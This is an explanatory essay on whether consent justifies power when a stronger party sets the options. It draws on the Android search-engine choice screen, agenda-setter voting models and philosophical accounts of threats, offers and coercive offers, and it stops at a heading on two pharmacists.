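# Consent when the stronger party sets the options

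## What consent does and what it means to control someone's options

To consent is to permit another person to do something that would otherwise wrong you. A patient consents to an operation, and a homeowner consents to a visitor walking in. People also use consent to defend larger arrangements, such as employment contracts, websites' terms of service and the authority of governments, usually by saying that everyone involved agreed. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about how much this shows when one party was far stronger and decided what the other could choose.

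The search engine on a phone is a small example. The European Commission found that Google had acted anticompetitively with Android, its phone operating system. From March 2020, Google showed owners of new Android phones in Europe a screen that asked them to pick a search engine. The Independent reported that the screen listed at most four companies. Google always had one place and auctioned the others. In the United Kingdom, the alternatives to Google were Bing, info.com and PrivacyWall. *Choice Screen Auctions* (Ostrovsky, 2020) showed that the mix of winners depended heavily on whether companies bid for each appearance or each installation.

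DuckDuckGo, a search engine that lost its place on Android's choice screen, wanted the screen to show the engines with the largest market share in each country, according to IT Pro's *DuckDuckGo slams Google's search engine auction as "fundamentally flawed"*. Google replied that Android gave its users unprecedented choice. In June 2021 Google dropped the auction for places on the screen, let any qualifying engine take part for free and lengthened the list, as Android Authority reported in *Android users in Europe may get more search choices after Google about-face* (2021). Google's share of European mobile searches had fallen only from 97.41 per cent to 96.77 per cent by then, according to Search Engine Land's *Google drops the auction from its search choice screen*. These figures are weak evidence of what people would pick from a better list, because they cover all phones and only new phones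 had the screen.

Someone who tapped "Bing" on that screen chose freely by any ordinary standard. Nobody threatened her, and she could read the names. Her tap settled which engine would answer the searches on her phone, but not whether three rivals were enough, whether an auction was a fair way to pick them, or whether Google was the right party to run it. A person's *option set* is everything she can actually choose in a situation, including refusing. The Bing user's option set was wider than the screen, since people could also download another search app and make it their default, as Google pointed out in *Changes to the Android Choice Screen in Europe*. The *option-setter* is the party who decides what is in another person's option set, which for the screen was Google.

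### Consent as a moral power

The simplest cases involve one act between two people. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Richard Pettigrew (2026) imagines visiting a house and admiring an ornament. If the owner offers it as a gift, he can take it home without doing wrong. In *Autonomy*, a chapter on medical ethics, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) give the example of a surgeon, who assaults a competent patient by operating on him unless he has given valid consent. Philosophers call consent a moral power because it can change what other people may do. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd compared it to magic in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), and in a later book review, *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, she wrote that it "turns trespasses into dinner parties, brutal batteries into football games".

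In *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, Healey (2018) argues that valid consent cancels a duty that one person owes to another. The person who receives consent no longer wrongs the giver by doing the act, but may still wrong somebody else or act wrongly overall. Two surgeons who agree to have sex do not wrong each other, but they seriously wrong a patient if they should be in the operating theatre saving that patient's life. Similarly, destroying a great painting may be wrong even if its owner permits it.

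Healey also describes a case in which someone who consented is still wronged. A patient agrees to either of two operations. The surgeon thinks one of them is much better for her but performs the other. Her consent released the surgeon from the duty not to cut her, but not from a separate duty of care, which the surgeon broke. Similarly, a person can accept any option set by someone else and still have a complaint against whoever set the options, if they owed her something better.

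*Valid consent* is agreement that succeeds in permitting an act that would otherwise wrong the person who agrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the standard conditions: the person must be capable of making the decision, have enough information and agree voluntarily. DeGrazia and Millum divide these into capacity, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and authorization (a sign of agreement, such as a signature or a nod). Their requirements for disclosure are much stricter than their requirements for understanding. In their example, Diego lets someone twist his sore neck too far. If the person is a friend who knows no more about necks than Diego does, his consent is valid. If the person is an osteopath who knows the danger but doesn't mention it, his consent is invalid. Diego understands the same amount in both cases, but the osteopath has used her superior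 knowledge to control his decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that many other writers think informed consent requires real comprehension.

Voluntariness likewise depends on control, which is different from how hard it is to say no. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, imagines offering a million pounds for a sofa to someone who badly needs money for the mortgage. Few people could refuse, but the sale is still valid. If the buyer instead threatened to beat the owner unless he sold, the sale would be invalid, even if the owner found threats easier to resist than money.

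Lawyers need a yes-or-no answer about whether consent is valid. In *Disconsents*, a survey of consent in American law, Levinson and Pozen (2026) observe that the law mostly treats consent as all or nothing, while its moral quality comes in degrees. That quality is lower when the person is under more pressure, has less information, or is less able to change the terms or go elsewhere, so legally valid consent can still deserve little weight.

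### Permission, fairness and legitimacy

People use the statement "she consented" to support three different claims: that the other party may now do a particular act, that a bargain is fair, or that the other party holds its power rightfully (*legitimacy*).

DeGrazia and Millum show how a person can give permission for an arrangement that is unfair to them. In their example, researchers infect healthy volunteers with malaria to test a drug. Studies like this usually pay several thousand pounds, but the researchers are recruiting in an area of high unemployment and realise that £500 would attract enough people. A volunteer there may be competent, well informed and under no threat. If the researchers wrong her, they do so by exploiting her, which DeGrazia and Millum define as taking advantage of someone's vulnerability to get an unfair distribution of benefits and burdens.

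Simmons (1998) does not separate the two questions in this way. *Forms and conditions*, an encyclopedia entry on consent, lists exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage alongside coercion among the things that stop consent from binding. On this view, consent to a bad enough bargain is not binding. DeGrazia and Millum's division is more useful for judging cases because it lets us conclude, often correctly, that the volunteer's consent is genuine and that the researchers owe her more money.

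Permission concerns one use of a power, while legitimacy concerns the standing power itself. A patient who lets a surgeon take out her appendix has not agreed that the hospital may decide which operations her town will have. Healey mentions a kind of consent that does cover a standing power, in which a person agrees to an authority such as a state and becomes liable to duties it will impose later. Some rules limit the standing power directly. For example, research participants can withdraw from a study at any point. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests this is because they would otherwise be under the researchers' arbitrary control, even if they had agreed to give up the right to withdraw.

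Whether consent gives permission and whether it makes the background rules legitimate are separate questions, and confusing them causes problems. Levinson and Pozen recount the argument of Robert Hale and Morris Cohen, American legal scholars of the early twentieth century, that workers accept jobs under coercion because the law itself creates their weak bargaining position. If this meant that workers' consent gave no permission, it would void nearly every employment contract, including the good ones. The argument is more persuasive as a claim that a worker's signature does not legitimise the property law that shaped her choices. A court could accept this and still hold a particular employer and worker to their contract.

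### Control of the body, the options and the preferences

In *Coercion*, the philosopher Michael Garnett (2018) distinguishes three ways one person can subject another to their will. They can obstruct or compel her body, for instance by pushing her through a door. They can arrange her options so that she has no acceptable alternative to doing what they want, as a robber does with a threat. Or they can shape her preferences, by manipulation or indoctrination, so that she wants to do it herself. *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention* uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's terms to distinguish the first two. Compulsion makes an alternative impossible, while coercion leaves it possible but makes it worse for the person who chooses it.

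Force, threats and the shaping of preferences raise different problems for anyone judging consent. A person held down by others has not agreed to anything. A person under threat has agreed, and whoever is judging must decide whether that agreement counts. Someone whose preferences another party has shaped agrees willingly and may see nothing to complain about.

Controlling a person's options is also different from reducing their number. Garnett describes a prisoner who has come to dread life outside jail. The warden wants information from her and threatens to corruptly arrange her immediate release unless she talks. Release would give her far more options than she has in her cell, yet the threat works extremely well. The number of options a person has is therefore a poor measure of how much she is controlled by whoever sets them.

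Someone who sets the options can also shorten the list without subjecting anyone to their will in Garnett's sense, because his account requires that the person see the alternative to complying as seriously bad. The phone owner who disliked all four search engines could install a fifth, so her *fallback*, meaning what a person is left with if they refuse, was tolerable. Google did control the screen, but its control was much weaker than a robber's control over a victim, and a judge should not describe the two in the same words.

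Consent may be valid even when one person has subjected another to their will. Garnett separates coercion as a wrong from coercion as a bad. Coercion as a wrong generally involves a proposal to violate someone's rights, and it can void an agreement. Coercion as a bad makes a person's life go worse by putting her at the service of someone else's purposes, and it can happen even when everyone stays within their rights. Garnett also distinguishes his idea, which describes interference itself, from *domination*, a term he takes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. A person is dominated when someone else has a power to interfere in her choices that she does not control, even if that power is never used.

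Controlling how a choice is presented falls between controlling the options and controlling the preferences. Some tricks of presentation come close to controlling the options. If a man lies to a traveller that a bridge is unsafe so that she will change her route, Garnett counts this as subjecting her to his will, since she now believes that she has no choice. Other tricks come close to controlling the preferences. DeGrazia and Millum describe a patient who asks his doctor to transfer his records to another practice. The doctor sighs and tells him how bad she feels, and he backs down out of guilt, even though every option is still open to him and she has told him nothing false.

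*Choice architecture* falls between changing people's options and changing their preferences. It is the way options are ordered, described and preselected, as distinct from what the options are. Google listed the four search engines on its screen in random order. A fixed order with Google at the top would have offered the same engines and left people's preferences alone, but it might still have changed which one they picked.

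### Whether agreement can justify the power behind it

The thesis is that a person's consent to one of a set of options cannot by itself justify the power of whoever set those options. Even if the thesis is true, the consent may be valid and the bargain may be good for both sides. The power may also be legitimate on other grounds, such as a democratic vote, supervision by a court or the benefits it brings.

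The opposing view is that competent adults may bind themselves to any terms they accept. One argument for it concerns welfare. People tend to know their own interests better than officials do, and, in the standard argument that Levinson and Pozen report, a voluntary exchange must benefit both parties because otherwise one of them would refuse. The other argument concerns autonomy. Feinberg, whom DeGrazia and Millum quote, held that self-rule requires "a right to err, to be mistaken, to decide foolishly". Anyone who sets aside an adult's agreement because the terms were poor takes a decision away from her, and may take away the best option she had. Some defenders of capitalism go further and hold, as Garnett describes their position, that a person who has suffered no illegitimate interference has perfect liberty. On that view, whoever set her options has nothing more to justify.

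Few legal systems fully accept the view that people can consent to any terms. Simmons notes that most will not enforce an agreement to become a slave. Levinson and Pozen describe two older American institutions that rested on consent. Under coverture, married women lost most of their common-law rights on the fiction that they had agreed to this by marrying. Under peonage, a form of forced labour, employers commonly bound Black workers by contract. Someone who holds that people can consent to any terms can easily reject coverture, because the consent was fictional. Peonage is harder to answer because the contracts existed. The defender has to show that the workers' consent was invalid or concede that there are some terms no one can validly accept.

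The thesis and its rival lead to the same conclusion about most everyday transactions. They differ on whether a large number of valid agreements proves that a company, an employer or a state may keep writing the terms.

Someone judging consent can ask the following questions in order, the last of which remains open even when the consent is valid. Who set the options, and what did they leave out? Was the proposal a threat or an offer, and if the person accepted it out of need, is the agreement valid? How did the option-setter present the choice? How did the person come to want what they chose? And what power does the stronger party still hold after the agreement?

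## Working out who set the options and what was left out

Before judging what someone's agreement proves, it helps to write down the choices she was offered, what she could fall back on if she refused, the feasible choices that nobody offered, and who could have offered them.

Suppose a school board asks a town to vote yes or no on a budget of $80 million. If residents vote no, state law limits the board to $20 million, and some schools will close. Most residents would like to spend about $50 million, which the board could have put on the ballot but didn't. The state legislature could also have helped by passing a law that left the schools with more money after a no vote.

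The board asked for the $80 million, but the legislature decided what a no vote would mean, so each can truthfully deny having both asked for the money and threatened to close a school. A resident who feels cornered is objecting to the combination, and she needs to know who controlled each part before she can complain to the right people.

A missing choice counts as left out only if somebody could have offered it. Residents would like to get $80 million schools for $20 million, but that option wasn't left out, because nobody could supply it. The record should also include choices that were not listed but were still available, such as the other search apps that Android users could install.

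### How a bad fallback widens agreement

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models votes on a single budget put forward by an agenda setter, meaning an option-setter who alone can make proposals. Voters either accept the budget or get the fallback. The setter wants to spend as much as possible, though not necessarily for selfish reasons. A school superintendent, for example, may sincerely believe the town needs better schools.

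Suppose a single voter's ideal budget is 50, and she dislikes spending ten too much and ten too little equally. If the fallback is 20, a no vote leaves her 30 below her ideal, so she will accept anything up to 80, which is 30 above it. The setter knows this, proposes 80 and gets it. For any fallback below 50, the most she will accept is 100 minus the fallback.

| Fallback | Most the voter will accept | Distance from her ideal |
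|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |

If the fallback is already above her ideal, at 60 for example, she will reject anything higher, so the setter does best to leave the fallback in place. The exact figures depend on her disliking overspending and underspending equally. Romer and Rosenthal prove without that assumption that when the fallback is below the ideal of the median voter (the one in the middle), lowering it never reduces the budget that a majority will approve and can increase it.

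A worse fallback therefore widens the range of things people will agree to, even though they vote freely. The voter who says yes to 80 shows only that she finds it no worse than 20, not that she thinks it is a sensible budget. Her yes leaves her exactly as far from her ideal as a no would have, so the setter takes the whole benefit of the deal, even though it is voluntary.

The result changes if a rival can make proposals too. The rival could beat an offer of 80 by offering 70. Someone else could then offer 60, and the bidding would stop at 50. The fallback would no longer affect the outcome, provided it was worse for her than 50. A judge can therefore check whether the terms people accept get worse whenever their fallback gets worse. If they do, somebody probably controls the proposals.

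Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge and must demolish the old one to do it. Three residents vote on the cost. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, if a new bridge is worth building at all, its best size does not depend on the condition of the old one. But the worse the old bridge is, the more the residents will approve spending on its replacement. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a new one so expensive that all three would have preferred a cheaper one.

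The model also implies that requiring more consent does not always protect people. Suppose one rule lets the board spend 40 without asking and requires approval only for more, while another requires approval for every dollar, so that a no vote leaves the schools with nothing. The voter has more to consent to under the second rule, but she ends up with a budget of 100 instead of 60. Romer and Rosenthal made a similar point about a bill in the US Congress that would have required federal programmes' budgets to be justified from zero every five years. They thought it might strengthen the agencies, because Congress would be unwilling to let an important programme's budget fall to zero. Levinson and Pozen similarly expect that, in American law, reforming only the rules of consent will typically fail to protect the weaker party.

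Oregon's school districts provide a test. Each district had a fallback, an amount it could raise without a vote, which depended on what it had spent in 1916 and in many districts was zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things being equal, districts with low fallbacks would end up with higher budgets. Comparing districts does not give very strong evidence, since those that spent a lot in 1916 may differ in other ways. A change in the law provided better evidence by letting districts, from 1987 to 1990, spend at least as much as in the previous year even if voters said no. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this "safety net" sharply limited school boards' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by using the fallback as a threat.

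Real votes are messier than the model, which assumes that the setter knows everyone's preferences and that the town votes once. Rosenthal (2012) acknowledged in *The Setter Model* that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Repeated voting can make the setter stronger. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) modelled a legislature in which the setter keeps making proposals, adapting each one to the result of the earlier votes. In many settings, including the division of a sum of money, the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback was, even though the legislators anticipate what she will do. This result applies to majority voting, where the people who lose can be outvoted. A person who decides only for herself can refuse anything worse than her fallback. So a long series of majority votes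 is not good evidence that each person agreed to the final outcome.

### Choices that never come up

The school board's control is easy to see because 50 is missing from the ballot. In many cases there is no ballot. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz raised this problem in reply to Robert Dahl, whose study of New Haven, Connecticut, looked at who got their way in decisions about redevelopment, schools and political nominations. Dahl found that different people prevailed on different issues and concluded that no single elite ran the city.

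In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz objected that Dahl had examined only the issues that came up for decision. People also have power when they can keep an issue from coming up. Bachrach and Baratz called this "nondecision-making" in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) and defined it as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

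Bachrach and Baratz give the example of a New Haven commission that considered the mayor's plans. The commission never vetoed a proposal, which Dahl took as a sign that it had almost no power. But Dahl also reported that the mayor was very good at guessing what the commission would accept. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that the commission might have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike. They applied the same reasoning to presidents. If a president sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass, his perfect record does not show that he controls Congress.

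A high rate of acceptance reveals little about who is in charge. Nearly all of a company's customers may accept its terms because the company took care to find out what they wanted, or because they have nowhere else to go. To tell these cases apart, a judge has to find out what else the company considered offering and why it didn't.

Bachrach and Baratz thought that if a researcher could find no grievance, not even one kept out of public view, the researcher should presume that people really agreed. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, thinks this inquiry stops too early. He says that A has power over B if A can get B to do what B does not want to do, but also if A can shape what B wants, for example through control of information, the mass media or upbringing. Someone who cannot imagine an alternative to her position, or who thinks it is natural, will not complain about it. Lukes argues that treating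 her silence as genuine agreement rules out manipulated agreement by definition.

The obvious objection is that nobody can observe a choice that never came up. The political scientist Nelson Polsby, whom Lukes quotes, noted that for every event, infinitely many alternatives did not happen. He was willing to count outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and did not get, but not to let an outside observer decide which outcomes residents ought to have wanted. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, added that the necessary data are hard or impossible to collect. He also argued, as Lukes reports, that when people fail to act as a theory of their interests predicts, a researcher cannot tell whether someone exercised power over them or the theory was wrong.

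Lukes replies that power may be present even where nobody can prove it, which is true but does not help someone who has to decide a case. His better reply is that a claim of hidden power can be tested. Whoever makes the claim has to give grounds for thinking that people would otherwise have acted differently, and explain how the powerful party stopped them.

His main example is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago passed controls in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. Gary depended on one company, US Steel, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson argued that people in Gary avoided the subject for years because they expected the company to object. US Steel hardly had to do anything, which makes the case resemble domination. One campaigner, who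 wished there had been a fight, remembered that its executives would agree that the pollution was terrible and then take no position.

The comparison answers part of Wolfinger's objection, since East Chicago gives some idea of what Gary might have done without a dominant employer. But it covers only one pair of cities, and Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked. The delay may therefore have had as much to do with the party as with the company. The method is still useful, because a judge trying to find out what an option-setter left out can look for a similar place where someone else set the options.

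Polsby's rule is a sensible starting point for deciding which missing choices to record. It includes those that people asked for, or that people in a similar position took when they could. This will miss some of the cases that worry Lukes, in which people have stopped wanting what they cannot have, but it keeps the judge from choosing what to record based on her own preferences.

### Why more options can be worse

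An option-setter who faces criticism may add choices, but these help the person choosing only if they include something she would rather have. The school board could add budgets of 90 and 100 to its ballot, and the voter would have four choices instead of two but be no better off.

Adding an option can harm even people who turn it down. In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that choices have drawbacks. Making a decision takes time and effort. Once someone has a choice, others can also blame her for the result and pressure her to choose as they would like.

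*Against the Right to Die* (1992), by the philosopher David Velleman, developed the idea that an option can harm someone who never uses it. When a patient cannot ask a doctor to end her life, nobody expects her to explain why she is alive. Once she can ask, staying alive becomes her choice, and her family or the people paying for her care may wonder why she made it. She may want to go on living without having to justify it, and the new option takes that possibility away. Some patients might even choose to die because they could not bear to be asked for reasons.

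Velleman also borrowed a bargaining example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A union negotiator who has no authority to accept a pay cut is in a strong position, because the employer knows there is no point in demanding one. If the members give her that authority, she may have to use it to get a contract.

An extra option cannot hurt someone who is free to ignore it if deciding is no burden to her and nobody else reacts to her having it. At work, these conditions often fail. Suppose an employer announces that staff may volunteer to answer messages at weekends. An employee who then spends Saturday with her phone off has declined to volunteer, and her manager may remember it when deciding on promotions. Before the announcement, her manager would have had no reason to notice.

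The announcement changed the employee's fallback from never having been asked to having said no. So when an option-setter says "we only added a choice", a judge should write down the fallback before and after the offer. The two will usually be about the same if people can decline without anyone finding out.

### Property and the power to withhold

Romer and Rosenthal's voters take their fallback as given, because the law has usually fixed it. Robert Hale, whose view of labour contracts Levinson and Pozen recount, asked much earlier what fixes the fallback of someone looking for a job. His *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) responds to a book by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to stop private people from compelling one another and, with some exceptions, to leave the economy alone. Hale argued that such an economy would still be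 full of compulsion, much of it enforced by the government.

His argument starts from what it means to protect property. The government stops people from taking things by violence, but it also forbids everyone except the owner to use a thing, even peacefully, unless the owner agrees. The owner can lift this ban, and can therefore ask for something in return. The owner of a bag of peanuts asks for five cents, and someone with no money may have to take a job he dislikes to earn it.

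Hale considers how such a person could get the food he needs. No law forbids the person to eat, but the law of property forbids him to eat food that belongs to someone else. He would need land to grow his own food, or equipment to make things to sell, and other people own both. He can escape these bans only by working for an owner on the owner's terms. Hale concludes that the law of property "coerces people into wage-work", unless they can produce their own food.

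Customers and workers can also apply pressure, by keeping their money or refusing to work. An employer who pays more than he needs to keep his workers alive and efficient does so out of generosity or because he is afraid they will leave. Hale contrasts him with a slave-owner, who feeds his slaves because they work better when fed and does not have to give in to anybody's will. On this account, high wages also result from coercion, by the workers. Hale writes that income is "the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons", and that these weapons are very unequal.

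Hale did not think that this condemned wages, profits or property. He wrote that to call an act coercive "is not by any means to condemn it". He objected that Carver noticed coercion in any law that would redistribute bargaining power but overlooked it in the laws that had distributed it in the first place. On this view, the record of who could have changed a worker's options includes the legislature, even if no employer did anything unusual.

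Writers on the left and the right now use Hale's argument to attack capitalism. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski (2026) answers them in a paper and a short post, both titled *Are Markets Coercive?*, by applying the argument to our bodies. The law forbids other people to use my kidney without my permission, and the state enforces that ban just as it does with land. If a dying patient needs the kidney and I refuse, then on Hale's reasoning I am coercing the patient. Zwolinski thinks this is absurd. He also sees a more general problem, that if coercion is everywhere, we cannot use the word to pick out the arrangements that deserve criticism.

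The kidney example works well against people who move directly from "property is coercive" to "property is unjust", because they would also have to call the right to refuse surgery unjust. It works less well against Hale, who had already accepted something very similar. A worker who refuses to work is also withholding the use of his body, and Hale said that the wages he gains this way are obtained by coercion. Hale could reply that I do coerce the patient, in his neutral sense of the word, and that I am entitled to do so.

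That reply leaves the second problem, which is how a judge can tell the bad cases from the harmless ones. Zwolinski accepts that markets are coercive in a descriptive sense and asks how much the coercion matters in each case. He does not go back to the libertarian view that voluntary exchange is never coercive. He points out that nobody can explain on that view why a competitive market is better than a monopoly, since neither involves coercion. For Zwolinski, coercion matters less when people have more alternatives, when their vital interests are safe and when power is widely spread. We should therefore worry about a company town or a labour market with a single employer, but usually not about a competitive market with a decent safety net.

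The setter model gives some support to these criteria. A safety net that raises the fallback from 0 to 40 lowers the most the voter will accept from 100 to 60. Competition between proposers lowers it to 50. Both changes improve what she gets without making her choice freer in the ordinary sense, since nobody was forcing her before.

The criteria can also conflict. In a town with one large employer, in a country with generous unemployment benefits, workers have few alternatives, but refusing a job does not put their food or housing at risk. On Zwolinski's approach, this would be less worrying than a company town without benefits and more worrying than a town with ten employers. That seems right. The benefits already protect the workers from having to accept terrible terms, which suggests that a government wanting to improve their position further should make it easier for other employers to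 move in or for workers to move away.

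## Telling an offer from a threat

People usually say that a threat takes options away and an offer adds one. If so, only threats can invalidate consent, because a person who turns down an offer is in the same position as before.

Threats and offers have the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company selling a cure. Each speaker proposes to do one thing if the listener pays and another if she doesn't. To tell threats from offers, we can compare the outcome the listener likes less with what would have happened without the proposal. The robber makes a threat because he will shoot his victim if she keeps her money, which is much worse than her ordinary walk home. A travel agent makes an offer because a customer who won't pay for a holiday goes without one, as she would have anyway.

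The *baseline* is the situation we compare a proposal to when deciding whether it makes someone better or worse off. In easy cases everyone agrees on it. Most philosophical disputes about coercion since the 1960s concern cases where people disagree about the baseline, or about whether we need one.

### The slave owner's proposal

The philosopher Robert Nozick set the terms of the debate in his essay "Coercion" (1969). According to the course notes *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), he holds that one person coerces another out of doing something by threatening a consequence that makes it much less attractive. The other person must know about the threat and hold back at least partly to avoid that consequence. If a man shouts "One more step, and you are dead!", meaning that he will shoot, and his listener stops because she thinks he is warning her about a loose rock, he has not coerced her, even though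 she did what he wanted.

Nozick said that a threat makes the consequences of an action worse than they would be in the "normal or natural or expected course of events". "Expected" can mean what usually happens or what people ought to do. Nozick illustrates this ambiguity with a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave has done. One day the owner says he will skip the next day's beating if the slave does a certain task.

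Suppose a day with no beating and no task is worth 0 to the slave, the task −3 and a beating −10. If he refuses, he gets −10. On the expected baseline, he was going to get −10 anyway. The proposal is therefore an offer, because refusing leaves him no worse off and agreeing leaves him 7 better off. On the moral baseline, the owner must not beat him, or own him at all, so he should be at 0 or higher. The proposal is then a threat, because refusing leaves him at least 10 below that baseline and even agreeing leaves him at least 3 below it.

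When the baselines give different answers, Nozick uses the one that the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the baseline in which nobody beats him, so the owner is threatening him. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which the recipient prefers the expected baseline. A dealer usually sells an addict a dose for $20, and one day says that the addict must also do an unpleasant job. We can suppose that morally the dealer should supply no drugs. The addict prefers the usual deal to getting no drugs, so the dealer is threatening him too.

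The recipient will normally prefer the baseline on which she does better, so Nozick's rule in effect counts a proposal as a threat if refusing it leaves her worse off than she would be on at least one of the two baselines. The rule gives plausible verdicts in both cases, but it is not clear why her preferences should decide. The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why they should matter only when the baselines differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that if they always mattered, a boss who threatened to fire people for not working would be coercing them, because most people would rather be paid for nothing.

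### Subtracting the proposer

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1973 that Nozick's expected baseline depends too much on habit. If a merchant raises his prices, his customers are worse off than they expected to be, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt's alternative baseline is what would have happened if the proposer had not intervened at all. The course notes *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026) call this the "subtraction baseline". Without the merchant, the customers would not have had his goods at any price, so refusing the new price leaves them no worse off.

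This baseline is too lenient. Suppose the drug dealer will supply the addict only if the addict beats somebody up. Without the dealer, the addict would have had no drugs, so refusing leaves him no worse off and the proposal does not count as a threat. Frankfurt nevertheless wanted to call it one, so he added that withholding a benefit can be a threat when the proposer has the other person in his power. This requires that the other person cannot easily get the benefit elsewhere and needs it to avoid serious harm, and that the proposer demands something unfair or improper in return.

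The condition about an improper price reintroduces moral judgement. Zimmerman answers it with a case from the philosopher Daniel Lyons. A donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. He has no duty to give, and his demand is just, yet he seems to be coercing the college.

Another difficulty is deciding how much to remove from the situation when we imagine it without the proposal. If we remove only the slave owner's proposal, the slave gets his usual beating, so the proposal is an offer, but if we remove the slave owner too, nobody beats the slave, so it is a threat.

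Frankfurt also thought that most threats do not coerce, even when they work. Someone who hands over his wallet because it is the sensible thing to do has still made a choice. In Frankfurt's strict sense, coercion requires a desire that the person cannot resist and does not want to act on, such as one produced by a pathological terror of bees. An offer can also produce such a desire, as in a man who cannot turn down fame but wishes he could. Few philosophers have accepted this view. Frankfurt's test may help us decide how much to blame someone for giving in, but it is less useful for judging the proposer, since the same proposal may coerce one person and leave another free.

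### Who closed off the better option

Zimmerman uses a morally neutral baseline, usually the expected one, and accepts that the slave owner is making an offer. He argues that it is a *coercive offer*, meaning a proposal that improves on a person's present situation and yet, on some views, forces them to accept. For Zimmerman, an offer is coercive if the proposer actively prevents the recipient from being in a feasible situation that she would strongly prefer to start from. The owner's offer is coercive because the slave would much rather be free and the owner stops him from leaving.

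Freeing the slave might cost the owner a fortune, but Zimmerman does not think this makes freedom unfeasible. In his view, what the proposer would lose affects whether an alternative is feasible when he is merely failing to help, but not when he is preventing the other person from having it.

Zimmerman's main illustration involves two factory owners on an island. The first kidnaps a man from the mainland, leaves him on the beach, and returns the next day to offer him a terrible job that will keep him from starving. The second had nothing to do with the kidnapping, but he finds the man before the first owner returns and offers him an equally terrible job. Both owners exploit the man, but only the first coerces him, because only the first took away his chance of a better job on the mainland. Similarly, Zimmerman is inclined to say that someone who quietly buys up all the penicillin and sells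 it at an outrageous price coerces his customers. If an accident destroyed everyone else's penicillin, the remaining seller would only be exploiting them.

Intentions may matter too. Zimmerman imagines two prosecutors who each charge a man with trafficking heroin and then offer to reduce the charge in return for information. One brought the charge because he thought he could prove it. The other has a weak case and brought the charge to frighten the man into a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second makes a coercive offer, but admits he does not know when intention is necessary.

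His test depends heavily on what counts as preventing something. In an encyclopedia entry also titled *Coercive Wage Offers*, Scott Anderson describes Lawrence Alexander's objection that capitalists could give all their capital to their workers, who would prefer that. If keeping the capital counts as preventing this, nearly every wage offer is coercive and the test no longer separates good offers from bad ones.

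Zimmerman could reply that a person who keeps her capital is merely not helping. But he is unsure about a similar case, in which a man steals one of your many cars and comes to depend on it for his living. You take it back, then offer to give it to him if he does an unpleasant task. You have removed him from a situation he preferred. If this still isn't coercion, the reason seems to be that you had a right to the car, and Zimmerman wanted an account that doesn't rely on rights. He also raises a real case from Youngstown, Ohio, where workers and local supporters tried to buy a steel plant that its owner was closing. A study had found the business viable, but nobody would lend them the money. Zimmerman doesn't say whether the lenders prevented a better alternative or only declined to fund it.

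The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the dispute over coercive offers may be mostly about words. If the first factory owner coerced the man, he did so by kidnapping him, and the job offer then took advantage of the kidnapping. A judge should record the two acts separately, whichever label she prefers, because the offer may come years after the act that made it hard to refuse.

### The millionaire and the sick child

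Joel Feinberg thought that an offer could be coercive even if the person making it had not caused the other person's trouble. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* recounts a case in which a woman's child will die without treatment she cannot afford, and a millionaire offers to pay for it if she has sex with him. Feinberg held that the millionaire coerces her because he arranges her options so that she must either agree or suffer something unacceptable. By Zimmerman's test, he does not coerce her, because he isn't preventing her from getting the money in some other way.

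The millionaire also gives the mother a way to save her child that she did not have before. Feinberg accepted this and called the proposal both coercive and freedom-enhancing, according to the course notes *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026). So even if threats remove options and offers add them, it doesn't follow that offers never coerce.

*Failures of Consent* (Feinberg, 1986) measures the pressure on someone by comparing what the proposer demands with what he threatens. Feinberg ranks ten demands, from betraying one's fellow soldiers down to pouring a cup of coffee, and ten threats, from a nuclear bomb down to the speaker's momentary annoyance. Pairing them gives a hundred proposals. The pressure is greatest in "pour me a cup of coffee or I will destroy your city" and least in "betray your fellow soldiers or I will be annoyed". Feinberg uses the recipient's own ranking, even if others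 would rank them differently.

That choice leads to odd results. If someone is terrified of being patted on the back, threatening to pat him could be seriously coercive. An extremely tempting offer might also be coercive if it creates as much pressure as a threat.

Feinberg sometimes considers who created the pressure as well as the pressure itself. In one of his examples, a chemical company's waste makes a neighbourhood dangerous and its houses worthless, and the company then offers the owners a paltry sum for them. He thinks their agreement is less than voluntary because the company created the danger. If an opportunistic property dealer makes the offer instead, Feinberg says that presumably the dealer did not coerce them, though he may have exploited them shamefully. The homeowners could be equally desperate in both versions, so the difference lies in what the company and the dealer did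 before making the offer.

### The two pharmacists and the moral baseline

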